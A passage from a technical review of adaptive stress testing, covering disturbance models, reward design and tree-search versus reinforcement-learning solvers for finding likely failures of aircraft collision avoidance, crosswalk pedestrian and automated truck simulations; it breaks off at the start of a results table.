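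The data source also limits what a model can cover. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) examines a radar-based model that stops at 500 feet above the ground, because radar positions are too uncertain below that, and others that reach down to 50 feet because they use positions that aircraft broadcast. According to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers have since built encounter models for small drones, air taxis, helicopter ambulances, gliders and balloons. When a new type of aircraft has too few records, they have to rely on expert knowledge.

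### Setting the model by hand

Koren and colleagues had no records of pedestrians and chose the numbers for the crosswalk themselves. Their Gaussian distribution has a spread of 0.01 for the pedestrian's sideways acceleration, 0.1 for acceleration in the walking direction and 0.1 for each sensor error. They say they chose the acceleration values to encourage pedestrians to cross the street with some sideways movement. The model is therefore partly a way to steer the search towards interesting runs, and it describes real pedestrians only loosely. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour could depend on where the car is and on how attentive the pedestrian is. Their model ignores the car's position, so a pedestrian is no more likely to step back when a car is approaching than when the road is empty.

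It is also unclear whether the three numbers are standard deviations or variances. Koren and colleagues write them with the usual symbol for a standard deviation but describe them as the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, which are variances. A sideways acceleration of 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 50 at every step if 0.01 is a standard deviation, but by only 0.5 if it is a variance.

Some testers build plausibility into the reward instead. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, an adversary steers several ships towards a vessel with a collision avoidance system, and the reward discourages abrupt changes of course. Such a penalty acts as a hand-set disturbance model, even if unintentionally, because subtracting a penalty *g* from the reward has the same effect on the ranking as using a density proportional to e^(−*g*). If nobody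 has checked the penalty against the courses of real ships, the search finds the smoothest collision, which may not be likely.

### Taking the model from a requirement

Warner and colleagues took their disturbance model from a limit on how inaccurate the truck's perception may be. Real sensors, they point out, have complicated, skewed error distributions that are expensive to measure and differ from one hardware configuration to the next. They used a Gaussian centred on zero instead, with standard deviations that grow with the distance to the nearest vehicle:

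σₓ = 0.02*x* + 1 and σᵧ = 0.00625*y* + 0.2,

where *x* is the distance along the road and *y* is the distance across it. If distances are in metres, the standard deviation along the road is 2 m for a vehicle 50 m ahead and 3 m for one 100 m ahead. Across the road it is about 0.22 m for a vehicle one lane (3.5 m) to the side.

Warner and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the distribution is an upper bound. A sensor that meets the requirement, they say, produces errors no larger than those in the model, so the truck should be at least as safe with the real sensor as it was in the simulation. This choice also means that nobody has to measure a sensor, and the findings still apply when the manufacturer changes suppliers, as long as the new sensor meets the same requirement.

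The conclusion follows if real errors have the same distribution as the model's, only scaled down, and if any sequence of errors that causes a collision would still cause one when scaled up, but neither condition is safe to assume.

Larger sensor errors can be less dangerous if the planner discards them. For example, a planner might discard any reading more than 1 m from the predicted value but be misled by the remaining forward errors of at least 0.5 m. Only forward errors between 0.5 m and 1 m would then cause harm. A sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 m produces such errors 9.3% of the time. A better sensor, with a standard deviation of 1 m, produces them 15.0% of the time, so it is more dangerous for this planner.

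The shape of the distribution matters at least as much. A sensor that is exactly right in 99% of its readings and wrong by 20 m in the other 1%, equally often in each direction, has a standard deviation of 2 m, so it meets the requirement at 50 m. The Gaussian model gives errors that large a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ instead of 1%. Skew causes a similar problem. Warner and colleagues found that a cut-in collision required errors biased to the left, and a sensor that tends to err to the left could cause such collisions much more often than a symmetric model with the same spread would suggest.

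A requirement also affects which failures rank first. At 50 m, the search assigns the same likelihood to an error of 2 m along the road as to an error of about 0.2 m across it, because the requirement allows those amounts. If a real sensor barely meets the limit in one direction but is far more accurate than required in the other, the search will overestimate the likelihood of errors in the second direction.

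### Errors that last

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent across time, except for any influence through the simulator's state. The truck's errors likewise come from a fresh Gaussian draw at every step. Independence is a reasonable assumption for some disturbances, but many real faults persist. For example, a camera mounted slightly crooked produces errors in the same direction all day.

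Suppose that the vehicle ahead stays 50 m away for 100 steps, so each reading has a standard deviation of 2 m, and that the truck collides if the average error over those steps is at least 1 m. The table gives the probability of a collision for three sensors.

| How the errors arise | Chance that the average error is at least 1 m |
|---|---|
| Every error is an independent draw | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| As above, but on one drive in 1,000 a crooked mounting adds 1 m to every reading | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
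| Half the variance comes from an offset that stays fixed for the whole run | 0.24 |

In the first row the errors are independent, so the average of 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.2 m, and an average of 1 m is five standard deviations away. In the second row a single fault causes the whole sequence, and the collision becomes about 1,700 times more likely. In the third row the collision happens on almost one run in four. But a single reading has a standard deviation of 2 m in every row (to within a millimetre), so all three sensors would pass a requirement that limits only this standard deviation.

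A search that assumes errors are independent between steps penalizes the bias again at every step. An error of 1 m is half a standard deviation and lowers the log-likelihood by 0.125, so 100 of them lower it by 12.5. If the simulator took 200 steps to cover the same number of seconds, the same misaligned camera would lower it by 25. Any failure that lowers the log-likelihood by less than the bias does will rank as more likely, even if the bias is what would actually cause collisions on the road.

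Assuming that disturbances are independent between time steps can also make some behaviour look too likely. Pedestrians don't accelerate forwards and backwards on alternate steps, but the model rates this as no less likely than speeding up steadily.

One remedy is to make the offset a separate disturbance that the search sets once, at the start of the run. For the sensor in the third row, an offset of 1 m then lowers the run's log-likelihood by 0.25 in total. Another is to let each value depend on the one before, as the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model does with turn rates. A pilot who is already turning will probably still be turning a second later, so the model doesn't treat a long, steady turn as dozens of separate coincidences.

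### Mahalanobis distance as a substitute

Some studies replace the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance *M*, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance is from the average one. Koren and colleagues call it a proxy for probability and penalize the search by log(1 + *M*) at every step. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer recommend a step reward proportional to the log-probability, but use *M* itself in their description of the crosswalk.

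In the ten-push example, adding up *M* without squaring it gives ten pushes of 1 the same total penalty as a single push of 10. The logarithmic penalty reverses the order that squaring gives.

| Penalty at each step | Ten pushes of 1 | One push of 10 and nine of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *M*²/2, the Gaussian log-likelihood without its constant | 5 | 50 |
| *M* | 10 | 10 |
| log(1 + *M*) | 6.9 | 2.4 |

The crosswalk search therefore ranks failures differently from the Gaussian model that Koren and colleagues describe, favouring a few large disturbances over many small ones.

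A penalty of *M* on one variable corresponds to the Laplace distribution. A penalty of log(1 + *M*) corresponds to a density proportional to 1/(1 + *M*), which falls so slowly that the total probability would be infinite. Unless the simulator limits how large a disturbance can be, there is no distribution under which the failure that the search ranks first is the most likely one.

The logarithmic penalty also penalizes small errors heavily. A single error of 0.1 standard deviations adds a penalty of 0.095, compared with 0.005 under the Gaussian. In the scene where the pedestrian starts two metres away, the collision that tree search found had a total reward of −131, which improved to −71 when Koren and colleagues set the sensor noise to zero. They explain that very small errors added up over the long simulation. Part of that sum probably comes from the logarithmic penalty and would be much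 smaller under the Gaussian log-likelihood.

Half the *squared* Mahalanobis distance has none of these problems, and can be better than the log-likelihood itself when the standard deviation changes during a run. In the truck's disturbance model, for example, the standard deviation is 1.2 m for a vehicle 10 m ahead and 2 m for one 50 m ahead, so a perfect reading has a higher density at 10 m. The difference is 0.51 log units per step, or about 51 over 100 steps. In a search that maximizes log-likelihood, keeping the two vehicles close together can therefore raise the log-likelihood by more than adding a 1 m error to every reading would lower it. With half the squared distance, a perfect reading adds no penalty, however far ahead the vehicle is. This amounts to measuring every disturbance in the standard Gaussian coordinates that structural engineers use for the design point.

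### How much the results depend on the model

In random simulation tests of TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, the estimated risk depended very strongly on the choice of encounters. Lee and colleagues reproduce results for three sets of simulated encounters. The probability that aircraft with ACAS X came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ on one set and 1.9 × 10⁻² on another, about a hundred times higher. ACAS X was safer than TCAS on all three sets, but its advantage ranged from 17% to 54%.

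Those figures concern the total probability of failure. The evidence on how individual failures rank consists mostly of known errors in the models. Lee and colleagues found some near-collisions in which a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. They consider these even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an early traffic alert and the simulator doesn't represent how they react to it. Lee and colleagues, Koren and colleagues, and Warner and colleagues don't report repeating a search on the same scene with a second disturbance model. Warner and colleagues leave other noise models, and the gap between simulation and real driving, to future work.

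A tester can partly check how the disturbance model affects the ranking of failures, with little computation, by rescoring the failures already found. If all the disturbances are Gaussian with fixed standard deviations, multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor doesn't change the order of failures of equal length, but changing only some of them can. Suppose that one failure needs a pedestrian to accelerate by 3 standard deviations, which lowers its log-likelihood by 4.5, and that another needs a sensor error of 4 standard deviations, which lowers its log-likelihood by 8. If the sensor's true standard deviation is 1.5 times what the tester assumed, the second reduction is only 3.6, and the second failure becomes the more likely one. Rescoring can't reveal failures that the search passed over because the original model made them too improbable, so a tester who seriously doubts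 the model has to run the search again.

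## Turning the objective into a reward

The search for the most likely failure only allows runs that end in failure. Reinforcement learning maximizes total reward without constraints, so the tester needs a reward whose total is highest for the most likely failure.

Lee and colleagues use a reward with three cases. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer describe a later version with more settings for the tester to adjust.

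| At this step, the run | Lee and colleagues | Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer |
|---|---|---|
| ends in failure | *R* | 0 |
| ends without failure | −*d* | −α − β*f*(*s*) |
| continues | log *p*(*x*) | −*g*(*x*) − η*h*(*s*) |

*R* is a bonus of zero or more. The *miss distance*, *d*, measures how close a run came to failing. The tester has to define it, and when no such measure exists, Lee and colleagues replace −*d* with a large negative constant. In the later version, α is a fixed penalty for not failing, *f*(*s*) measures closeness, and β sets its weight. The function *g*(*x*) is the penalty for a disturbance, and η*h*(*s*) is an optional hint at each step. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* still presents the first version as the general design in 2026.

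The rewards for the steps before a failure add up to the log-likelihood of the run. Every failure gets the same bonus, so the failure with the highest total is also the most likely one. This ranking depends on giving later rewards full weight, because otherwise an improbable disturbance late in the run would lower the total less than the same disturbance at the start.

The signs in the later version need checking before it is programmed. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer recommend making *g* proportional to the log-probability, but the reward subtracts *g*, so the agent would get the highest reward for the least probable disturbances. *g* has to be proportional to the negative log-probability instead. For the crosswalk, they also print α and β as negative numbers, which would reward the agent for keeping the pedestrian away from the car.

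### How large the gap must be

Failing has a cost, because it takes disturbances. In the first version, the most likely failure beats a given safe run only if

*R* + *d* > (log-likelihood of the safe run) − (log-likelihood of the failure).

The left side is the difference between the rewards for failing and not failing, and the right side is how much lower the failure's log-likelihood is than the safe run's. The inequality has to hold for every safe run. In the ten-push example, doing nothing has a log-likelihood of −9.19 and the most likely failure has one of −14.19, a difference of 5. If not failing carries a fixed penalty of 4, doing nothing scores −13.19, which is still higher than −14.19, so an optimal agent leaves the object alone.

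Lee and colleagues require the gap to be "sufficiently large". Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer go further and say that, hints aside, even a highly unlikely failure clearly outscores any run without one. That is true only if α exceeds the reward the failure loses for being unlikely. Their examples use penalties of 10,000, 100,000 and infinity, and only the infinite one guarantees this. But an infinite penalty gives every safe run the same total, so the agent can't learn which came closest to failing.

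The tester can't calculate the negative log-likelihood of the most likely failure in advance, because the search hasn't found that failure yet. But once the search finds any failure, that failure's negative log-likelihood is an upper bound on the value for the most likely one, so a penalty above this bound is large enough.

A miss-distance penalty alone may not create enough of a gap between the rewards for failure and non-failure, even when it makes doing nothing unattractive. Suppose the bonus is zero, which *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes as the usual choice, and the agent loses 0.8 for every unit by which the object falls short of 10. Doing nothing now scores −17.19, well below the −14.19 of the most likely failure. But eight-tenths of the push needed for failure, spread evenly, takes the object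 to 8. This lowers the log-likelihood by 3.2 and adds a miss-distance penalty of 1.6, for a total score of −13.99, which is higher than the failure's. The agent's best choice is therefore a near miss, because the miss-distance penalty shrinks to zero as the object approaches 10. Adding a fixed penalty α above 0.2 for not reaching failure would correct this.

Lee and colleagues' derivation obscures the trade-off. It starts from the agent's total, which is a sum of log-likelihoods plus the bonus or minus the miss distance. The last line replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of the densities but leaves the bonus and the miss distance unchanged. Lee and colleagues justify this step by the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm is concave, and neither property would permit the step. Taking a logarithm is guaranteed to preserve the order of an expression's values only when it is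 applied to the whole expression, not to one term in a sum.

The step doesn't change how failures rank against each other, since they all have the same bonus, but it can change whether failing scores higher than not failing. In the ten-push example, the product of the densities is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for doing nothing and 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the most likely failure. Under the last line of the derivation, a gap of 1 is nearly 10,000 times larger than it needs to be for the failure to score higher. In the reward the agent receives, a gap of 1 is too small by 4, so the agent does nothing.

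### What a large penalty costs

Once the penalty α is large enough, increasing it further doesn't change which run is best, but it can still change what the agent learns. The agent learns from a limited number of runs, and its policy is often partly random, so the same policy sometimes causes a failure and sometimes misses. Raising the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth 5 units of log-likelihood when α is 500, and 100 units when α is 10,000. At the higher value, the agent gains by using much less probable disturbances to make failure slightly more certain.

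The ten-push example shows the effect. Suppose the agent chooses where to aim, and the randomness in its policy scatters the final position around that point with a standard deviation of 1. With α at 10 and no miss-distance term, its best aim is 11.6. About 94% of runs then fail, but aiming there lowers the log-likelihood by 6.7, compared with 5 for aiming at exactly 10. With α at 1,000, its best aim is 13.4, which makes more than 99.9% of runs fail but lowers the log-likelihood by 8.9.

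The best published evidence on this comes from the commercial truck. Warner and colleagues trained an agent with four values of α and kept the other settings fixed.

| Penalty α | Share of runs that failed | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |

Between the smallest and the largest penalty, the failure rate roughly doubled and the mean log-likelihood fell by about 2,900. Warner and colleagues conclude that a small α makes the disturbances more probable and the failures fewer. The relation isn't monotonic, though. A penalty of 1,000 produced more failures and a higher mean log-likelihood than 500, and 5,000 produced fewer failures than 1,000. Some of this pattern may be chance, because each setting had only 300 training episodes and they don't report how much the results vary between repeated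 training runs. The log-likelihoods also count only the steps up to the collision, so they partly reflect how soon the truck crashed.

In these experiments, Warner and colleagues subtracted α plus 1,000 for each unit of the smallest distance between the truck and another vehicle. If the unit is a metre, a run in which the truck came no closer than 2 m to another vehicle lost a further 2,000, which is four times the smallest α.

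Much of the low likelihood at α = 10,000 probably came from incomplete learning. When Warner and colleagues kept that penalty but let the algorithm store ten times as much experience, the mean log-likelihood rose from −5,360 to −3,182 and the failure rate rose slightly, to 98%. A tester who sees improbable failures should therefore try improving the solver before reducing the penalty.

Warner and colleagues also noticed that their agent added unnecessary errors to the right before the collision, although the collision required errors to the left. They attribute this to the agent's pursuit of reward. An error of zero has the highest density, so the rightward errors can't have raised the reward directly. They may have raised it indirectly, for example by bringing the vehicles closer together, since the disturbance model gives small errors a higher density at shorter distances. Or the agent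 may have needed more training.

### How a miss distance can mislead

Without a miss distance, the agent learns little about how to cause a failure until it happens to find one. Lee and colleagues say a suitable miss distance can greatly accelerate the search. If the penalty is large enough, the miss distance doesn't change which failure is best, because it only applies to safe runs. But it does affect which failures the agent finds first, and an agent with a limited number of runs may never find better ones.

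At the crosswalk, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer measure closeness by the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run. Suppose that in one safe run, the car stops 1 m from the pedestrian and stays there. In another, sensor errors hide the pedestrian, and the car passes 1.5 m behind him at 25 miles per hour without braking. When that run ends three seconds later, the car is more than 33 m away. If β is 1,000 per metre, the first run loses 1,000 and the second loses about 33,000. The car in the second run would have hit a slightly slower pedestrian, but the reward directs the agent towards the first, where the easiest way to cause a collision is for the pedestrian to walk into the stationary car.

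Warner and colleagues use the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run, so the agent loses no reward when they move apart afterwards. But this measure would still rank the calm stop at 1 m as closer to failure than the fast pass at 1.5 m. A measure that accounts for speed, such as the time left before a collision, would do better here.

The scale of the miss distance also matters, because the agent adds it to log-likelihoods. Moss and colleagues tested software that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. They counted a turn as a failure if its predicted length differed too much from the length implied by its angle and radius. They multiplied the miss distance by 100 so that the log-likelihood would not dominate it, but concluded from the results that the miss distance was still a noisy measure of the true distance to failure.

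Moss and colleagues also wanted severe failures to score higher. They let the miss distance *d* become negative beyond the failure threshold and gave the agent log *p* − *d* at the end of each run, multiplied by 100 if the run had failed. The multiplication, which they call a bonus, raises the score only when log *p* − *d* is positive. Suppose two runs each have a log-likelihood of −200. A mild failure with a miss distance of −100 scores −10,000, while a safe run with a miss distance of +100 scores −300. At that likelihood, the bonus helps only failures with a miss distance below −200. The search found severe failures, and 4,394 of its 5,000 runs failed, but Moss and colleagues caution that the reward may not suit other problems.

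Hints at each step can also change which failure ranks first because, unlike the miss distance, they count in runs that fail. Suppose the hint subtracts 1 at each step for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. Over 100 steps, a run that ends in a collision with an average separation of 10 m scores 500 more than one with an average of 15 m, which could easily outweigh the difference in their log-likelihoods.

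Rewarding the *change* in distance avoids this. The agent gains 1 for every metre the car and pedestrian move closer and loses 1 for every metre they move apart, so the total is the starting distance minus the final distance. Every collision from the same start then receives the same total, so the ranking of failures doesn't change. This is an example of *reward shaping*, and Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out the theory behind it. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) applies the theory to a tree search that plans reliability tests, so that the intermediate rewards guide the search without changing which sequence of tests is best. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer don't require their hint to leave the best solution unchanged.

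### Rewarding variety

Even with a correctly scaled reward, a search can return failures that are of little use to an engineer. Corso, Du and colleagues used a tree search with the standard reward to find 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, the leading car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car.

Their first remedy, *reward augmentation* for variety, gives each failure a bonus proportional to its average distance from the best failures already found. To compare two trajectories, their program divides each into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between corresponding centres. With this reward and the same number of iterations, the search again found 25 failures. The pedestrian caused 15 of them. In four, the leading car braked too little and came too close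 to a pedestrian, and in the other six, the second car came too close to the first.

Engineers can act on the ten new failures, but the bonus changes what the search optimizes. A less probable failure can now outrank a more probable one because it differs from those already found, so the top result is not necessarily the most likely failure. The same run also gets a different reward depending on what the search has already found. Since the comparison uses only positions, two different paths that expose the same flaw count as different failures.

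### Rewarding blame

To deal with the unavoidable collisions, Corso, Du and colleagues changed the definition of the failure event. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines safe distances between road users and how each must respond when the distance becomes unsafe. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions. The program labels the car's behaviour at each step as proper or improper, and a collision counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a limit that the tester sets.

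A run that ends without such a collision receives −α − β × (improper share). The share replaces the miss distance, on the assumption that a car is more likely to crash if it behaves improperly more often. But the printed formula lowers the reward as the share rises, so the sign of the β term is probably a mistake.

Corso, Du and colleagues trained one agent with the standard reward and one with the new reward on the crosswalk scene with one pedestrian, then sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the standard reward, the car was blameless in most collisions. In one of them, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor errors caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front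 of it.

Rules of blame are open to dispute. Corso, Du and colleagues set the car's response time to zero because their simulated car reacts without delay. With their values for braking and acceleration, a car travelling at 11.2 m/s must then stay 9.1 m from a stationary obstacle and brake as soon as it comes closer. With a response time of one second, the safe distance rises to 22.5 m, but the rules don't require the car to brake during the first second of danger.

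Suppose an obstacle appears 15 m ahead, and the car waits a second before braking. By then the obstacle is 3.8 m away, and the car can't stop in time. The car behaved properly under the braking rule if the response time is set to one second, but if it is set to zero, the car behaved improperly for about half a second before it braked and may be to blame for the crash. Corso, Du and colleagues warn that industrial users should choose these values carefully because they affect which failures the search finds.

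There is still no settled rule for which collisions to reward. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) train another vehicle to cause collisions on a simulated highway. It gets a bonus only for "valid" collisions, in which it kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. Their safe-distance rule draws on ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated vehicles. They assume a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, compared with zero in an earlier system, although they cite reports that automated vehicles should react in about 0.1 seconds. If both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 5 m for a reaction time of zero, 7.5 m for 0.1 seconds and 10 m for 0.2 seconds. A collision that begins with the other vehicle cutting in 8 m ahead is therefore valid with a reaction time of zero or 0.1 seconds, but not with the 0.2 seconds they chose.

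Humeniuk and colleagues found that this reward produced more valid failures than one that treats all collisions equally, for both driving policies they tested. The same rules define the reward and the score, so the comparison is evidence that the reward steers the search as intended, but the rules themselves remain untested. Their reward also has no log-likelihood term, so a collision can count as valid even if it requires a sequence of manoeuvres that real drivers almost never make.

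Even when another driver is to blame for a crash, the car being tested might have been able to avoid it. Humeniuk and colleagues discard every collision that follows an unsafe cut-in, even if prompt braking would have prevented it. Good drivers often avoid such crashes, and a tester who discards them all can't find out whether the driving policy does too.

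## How the search is carried out

The *solver* is the algorithm that looks for the run with the highest reward. Lee and colleagues used tree search, which keeps a growing record of what it has tried. Koren and colleagues added deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances.

### Seeds in place of disturbances

Lee and colleagues received the aircraft collision avoidance system as a compiled program that kept its own memory between calls. They could not read or set that memory. This makes searching harder, because comparing two ways of continuing a run requires starting both from the same moment.

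The search uses the simulator's random number generator. A computer's random numbers come from a formula that starts from an integer, the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. At each time step the agent chooses a seed instead of a disturbance. The simulator gives the seed to its generator, draws a disturbance from the disturbance model and moves forward one step. It then tells the agent the density of the disturbance, the miss distance and whether the run has failed, but not the disturbance itself.

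The seeds used so far determine everything that has happened in a run, so they can identify its state. After seeds 35 and 50, the state is [35, 50], and the search returns to it by resetting the simulator and replaying those seeds. This works only if every random number in the simulator comes from the seeded generator. If one module has its own generator, the replay can end in a different state.

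### Growing the tree

Monte Carlo tree search keeps a tree whose nodes are lists of seeds. The root is the empty list and represents the point before the first step. For each seed tried at a node, the algorithm stores the number *n* of runs that have used it there and the average reward *Q* that those runs collected from that node onwards. Every iteration simulates one run from start to finish.

The run moves down the tree from the root. At a node with *N* visits, the algorithm adds a new random seed if the node has fewer than *kN*ᵅ seeds, where *k* and α are constants that the tester sets. Otherwise it takes the existing seed with the highest value of

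*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*).

The square root is larger for seeds with few runs, so the search returns to them occasionally, and *c* controls how often. When the run reaches a list of seeds that isn't in the tree, the algorithm adds the list as a node and finishes the run with random seeds, a stage called the *rollout*. It then updates *n* and *Q* for every seed it chose on the way down the tree.

Disturbances are continuous, so every new seed gives a value the search has never tried. Without the limit on new seeds, the search would use each seed only once and the averages would be meaningless.

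The ten-push example can be worked by hand if it is cut to two pushes. A run fails if the object ends at 2 or beyond. With the constant left out, each push *x* lowers the reward by *x*²/2, and a safe run loses another 5 for every unit the object ends short of 2. The most likely failure is two pushes of 1, with a reward of −1. The example uses *k* = 1, α = ½ and *c* = 2.

| Iteration | Seeds | Pushes | Final position | Reward | New node |
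|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 80 | −0.6, 0.2 | −0.4 | −12.2 | the root |
| 2 | 35, 61 | 0.8, 0.4 | 1.2 | −4.4 | [35] |
| 3 | 9, 77 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.0 | −6.25 | [9] |
| 4 | 35, 50 | 0.8, 1.3 | 2.1 (failure) | −1.17 | [35, 50] |

The tree is empty at first, so iteration 1 only creates the root and finishes at random. In iteration 2 the root has its first counted visit and no seeds, so the algorithm adds seed 35. In iteration 3 the root has one seed, which is below the limit of √2, or 1.41, so the algorithm adds seed 9. In iteration 4 the root has two seeds, which is above the limit of 1.73, so the algorithm reuses one. Both have been used once and get the same bonus, so it picks 35, which has the better average. At the node [35] it draws a new seed, 50, and the object fails. The average for seed 35 rises to −2.78.

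In iteration 5 the limit is exactly 2, so the search still can't add a third seed. Seed 35 now scores −1.12 and seed 9 scores −3.90, so the search goes back to seed 35. If *c* were above about 10, the search would try seed 9 again instead. A sensible value of *c* therefore depends on the size of the rewards, which the tester doesn't know well before the search starts.

Lee and colleagues also store the best complete run, because the tree may not contain all of its seeds. For example, seed 61 in iteration 2 came from the rollout and isn't in the tree, although it was part of the best run so far for two iterations. The final output is the stored list of seeds, which anyone with the same simulator can replay to reproduce the failure.

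The tree stays shallow because, with these constants, a node with *N* visits has about √*N* seeds. If a million runs were spread evenly, the root would have 1,000 seeds with 1,000 visits each, each of those nodes would have about 32 seeds with 31 visits each, and the tree would end after about five levels. The formula directs more visits to promising seeds, so some branches go deeper, but in a run of 100 steps the rollout still chooses most of the disturbances at random. For long runs, Corso and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to commit to the best first disturbance after a certain number of iterations and restart the search from there, although a bad early commitment can't be undone.

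### What seeds gain and lose

Seeds let a tester search a simulator without access to its state. Large simulators often consist of many modules that each keep their own state, and collecting it all can take a lot of programming, whereas setting one global seed is usually easy. Random seeds also produce disturbances in the proportions that the disturbance model specifies, so the rollouts are realistic without further work.

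The main disadvantage is that similar seeds don't give similar disturbances. Seed 50 might give a push of 1.3 and seed 51 a push of −0.9. To get a slightly smaller push, the search has to draw new seeds until one happens to produce it.

A single seed also sets all the disturbances in a step. At the crosswalk, one pedestrian involves six disturbances. If they are independent Gaussians, a random seed puts all six within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero about once in four million draws. With two pedestrians and twelve disturbances, this happens about once in 15 trillion draws. It is therefore very hard to find, by searching over seeds, a run in which all disturbances stay near zero except those that cause the failure.

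If the simulator lets the tester set disturbances directly, tree search can make the coarse choices and a numerical optimizer the fine ones. In a 2018 method described by Corso and colleagues, each node represents a region of disturbance values, and the optimizer searches for the best values inside it. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses tree search to test language models, with one tree for exploring new topics and another for trying variations of a test case. It favours nodes that often lead to failures and have had few visits, so it searches for recurring failures rather than the most likely one.

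### A neural network as the adversary

Koren and colleagues replaced the tree with a neural network. The network takes the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws the next disturbances. This Gaussian is the agent's policy and is separate from the disturbance model, which only determines the penalty.

After each batch of runs, the training algorithm estimates whether the rewards that followed each disturbance were better or worse than usual for that state. It then adjusts the network to make the disturbances that did better than usual more probable. These estimates are noisy, and a large change based on a bad estimate can ruin the policy. Koren and colleagues used *trust region policy optimization*, which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

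A network gives similar outputs for similar states, so what the agent learns in one run carries over to others. The agent can also gradually shrink an unnecessary disturbance, which a search over seeds cannot do. However, this first version needed access to the simulator's state.

It also gave later rewards less weight, multiplying the weight by 0.99 at each step. A disturbance at the hundredth step therefore counts only 37% as much as one at the first, which distorts the ranking of failures.

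The method Koren and colleagues used discards each batch of runs after one update. According to Corso and colleagues, newer *actor-critic* methods train a second network to predict future reward and can reuse old runs, which reduces the number of simulations needed. The agent that Warner and colleagues trained against the commercial truck in 2026 stored earlier experience for reuse. The solver comparisons below date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how good the best current solvers are.

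### The crosswalk comparison

Koren and colleagues compared the two solvers on three versions of the crosswalk. Two versions have a single pedestrian, who starts two metres from the middle of the car's lane in one and four metres from it in the other. The third has two pedestrians who walk towards each other, one starting two metres from the middle of the lane and the other starting five metres from it on the opposite side. Both solvers found collisions in all three versions.

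| Scene | Simulator calls, tree search | Reward, tree search | Same path with sensor noise set to zero | Simulator calls, deep RL | Reward, deep RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian at 2 m | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian at 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

The rewards use the logarithmic penalty on Mahalanobis distance, so they aren't log-likelihoods, but a higher reward still means smaller disturbances. Deep reinforcement learning did better than tree search in every scene. In the two-metre scene, tree search had the pedestrian almost stop and then turn sharply into the car, while deep reinforcement learning found a smoother path with less acceleration.

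With two pedestrians, the difference was larger. Only the pedestrian who starts five metres away gets hit, so the other should hold course. Tree search couldn't produce this because one seed sets the movements of both. The pedestrian who wasn't hit held course for a while and then accelerated hard towards the far side of the road, which needlessly lowered the reward.

The rewards also suggest that tree search did little to make its disturbances more probable. If the seeds draw from the same Gaussian that the penalty uses, random disturbances for one pedestrian reduce the reward by about 119 over 100 steps, or 77 with the sensor noise set to zero. For two pedestrians, the figures are about 147 and 103. Tree search lost similar amounts in the two-metre and two-pedestrian scenes. Its collisions there look like random runs that happened to end badly, so they seem closer to typical failures than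 to the most likely one.

Koren and colleagues say that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the simulator calls that tree search did. According to the table, this is true of the two-metre scene (0.16%) and the scene with two pedestrians (0.06%), but not of the four-metre scene (43%).

Koren and colleagues calculated the tree search figures by averaging the calls until the first collision over 100 searches and multiplying by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. They don't describe a similar adjustment for deep reinforcement learning. A single tree search needed on average 4.9 million calls in the two-metre scene, 18,500 in the four-metre scene and 16.1 million with two pedestrians. Deep reinforcement learning used about 16% as many calls as a single tree search in the two-metre scene and 6% as many with two pedestrians. It used 43 times as many in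 the four-metre scene, where almost any undisturbed run ends in a collision, but with those calls it found a much more probable failure. The trained agent also had access to the simulator's state, which tree search did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the solver.

### One adversary for many starts

The objective fixes the starting conditions of the run, but an engineer usually cares about a range of them. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) vary five quantities: the pedestrian's position along and across the road, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's position and speed. Dividing each range in two gives 32 regions and dividing each in three gives 243, so training a separate adversary for every region soon becomes impractical.

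A single adversary was trained on random starting conditions from the whole range. It uses a *recurrent* network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The network's inputs are the starting conditions and its own previous disturbances. These determine the state of a deterministic simulator, so the network no longer has the earlier version's disadvantage of needing to read the state.

| Solver | Starts with a collision, out of 32 | Average reward of the collisions | Best reward |
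|---|---|---|---|
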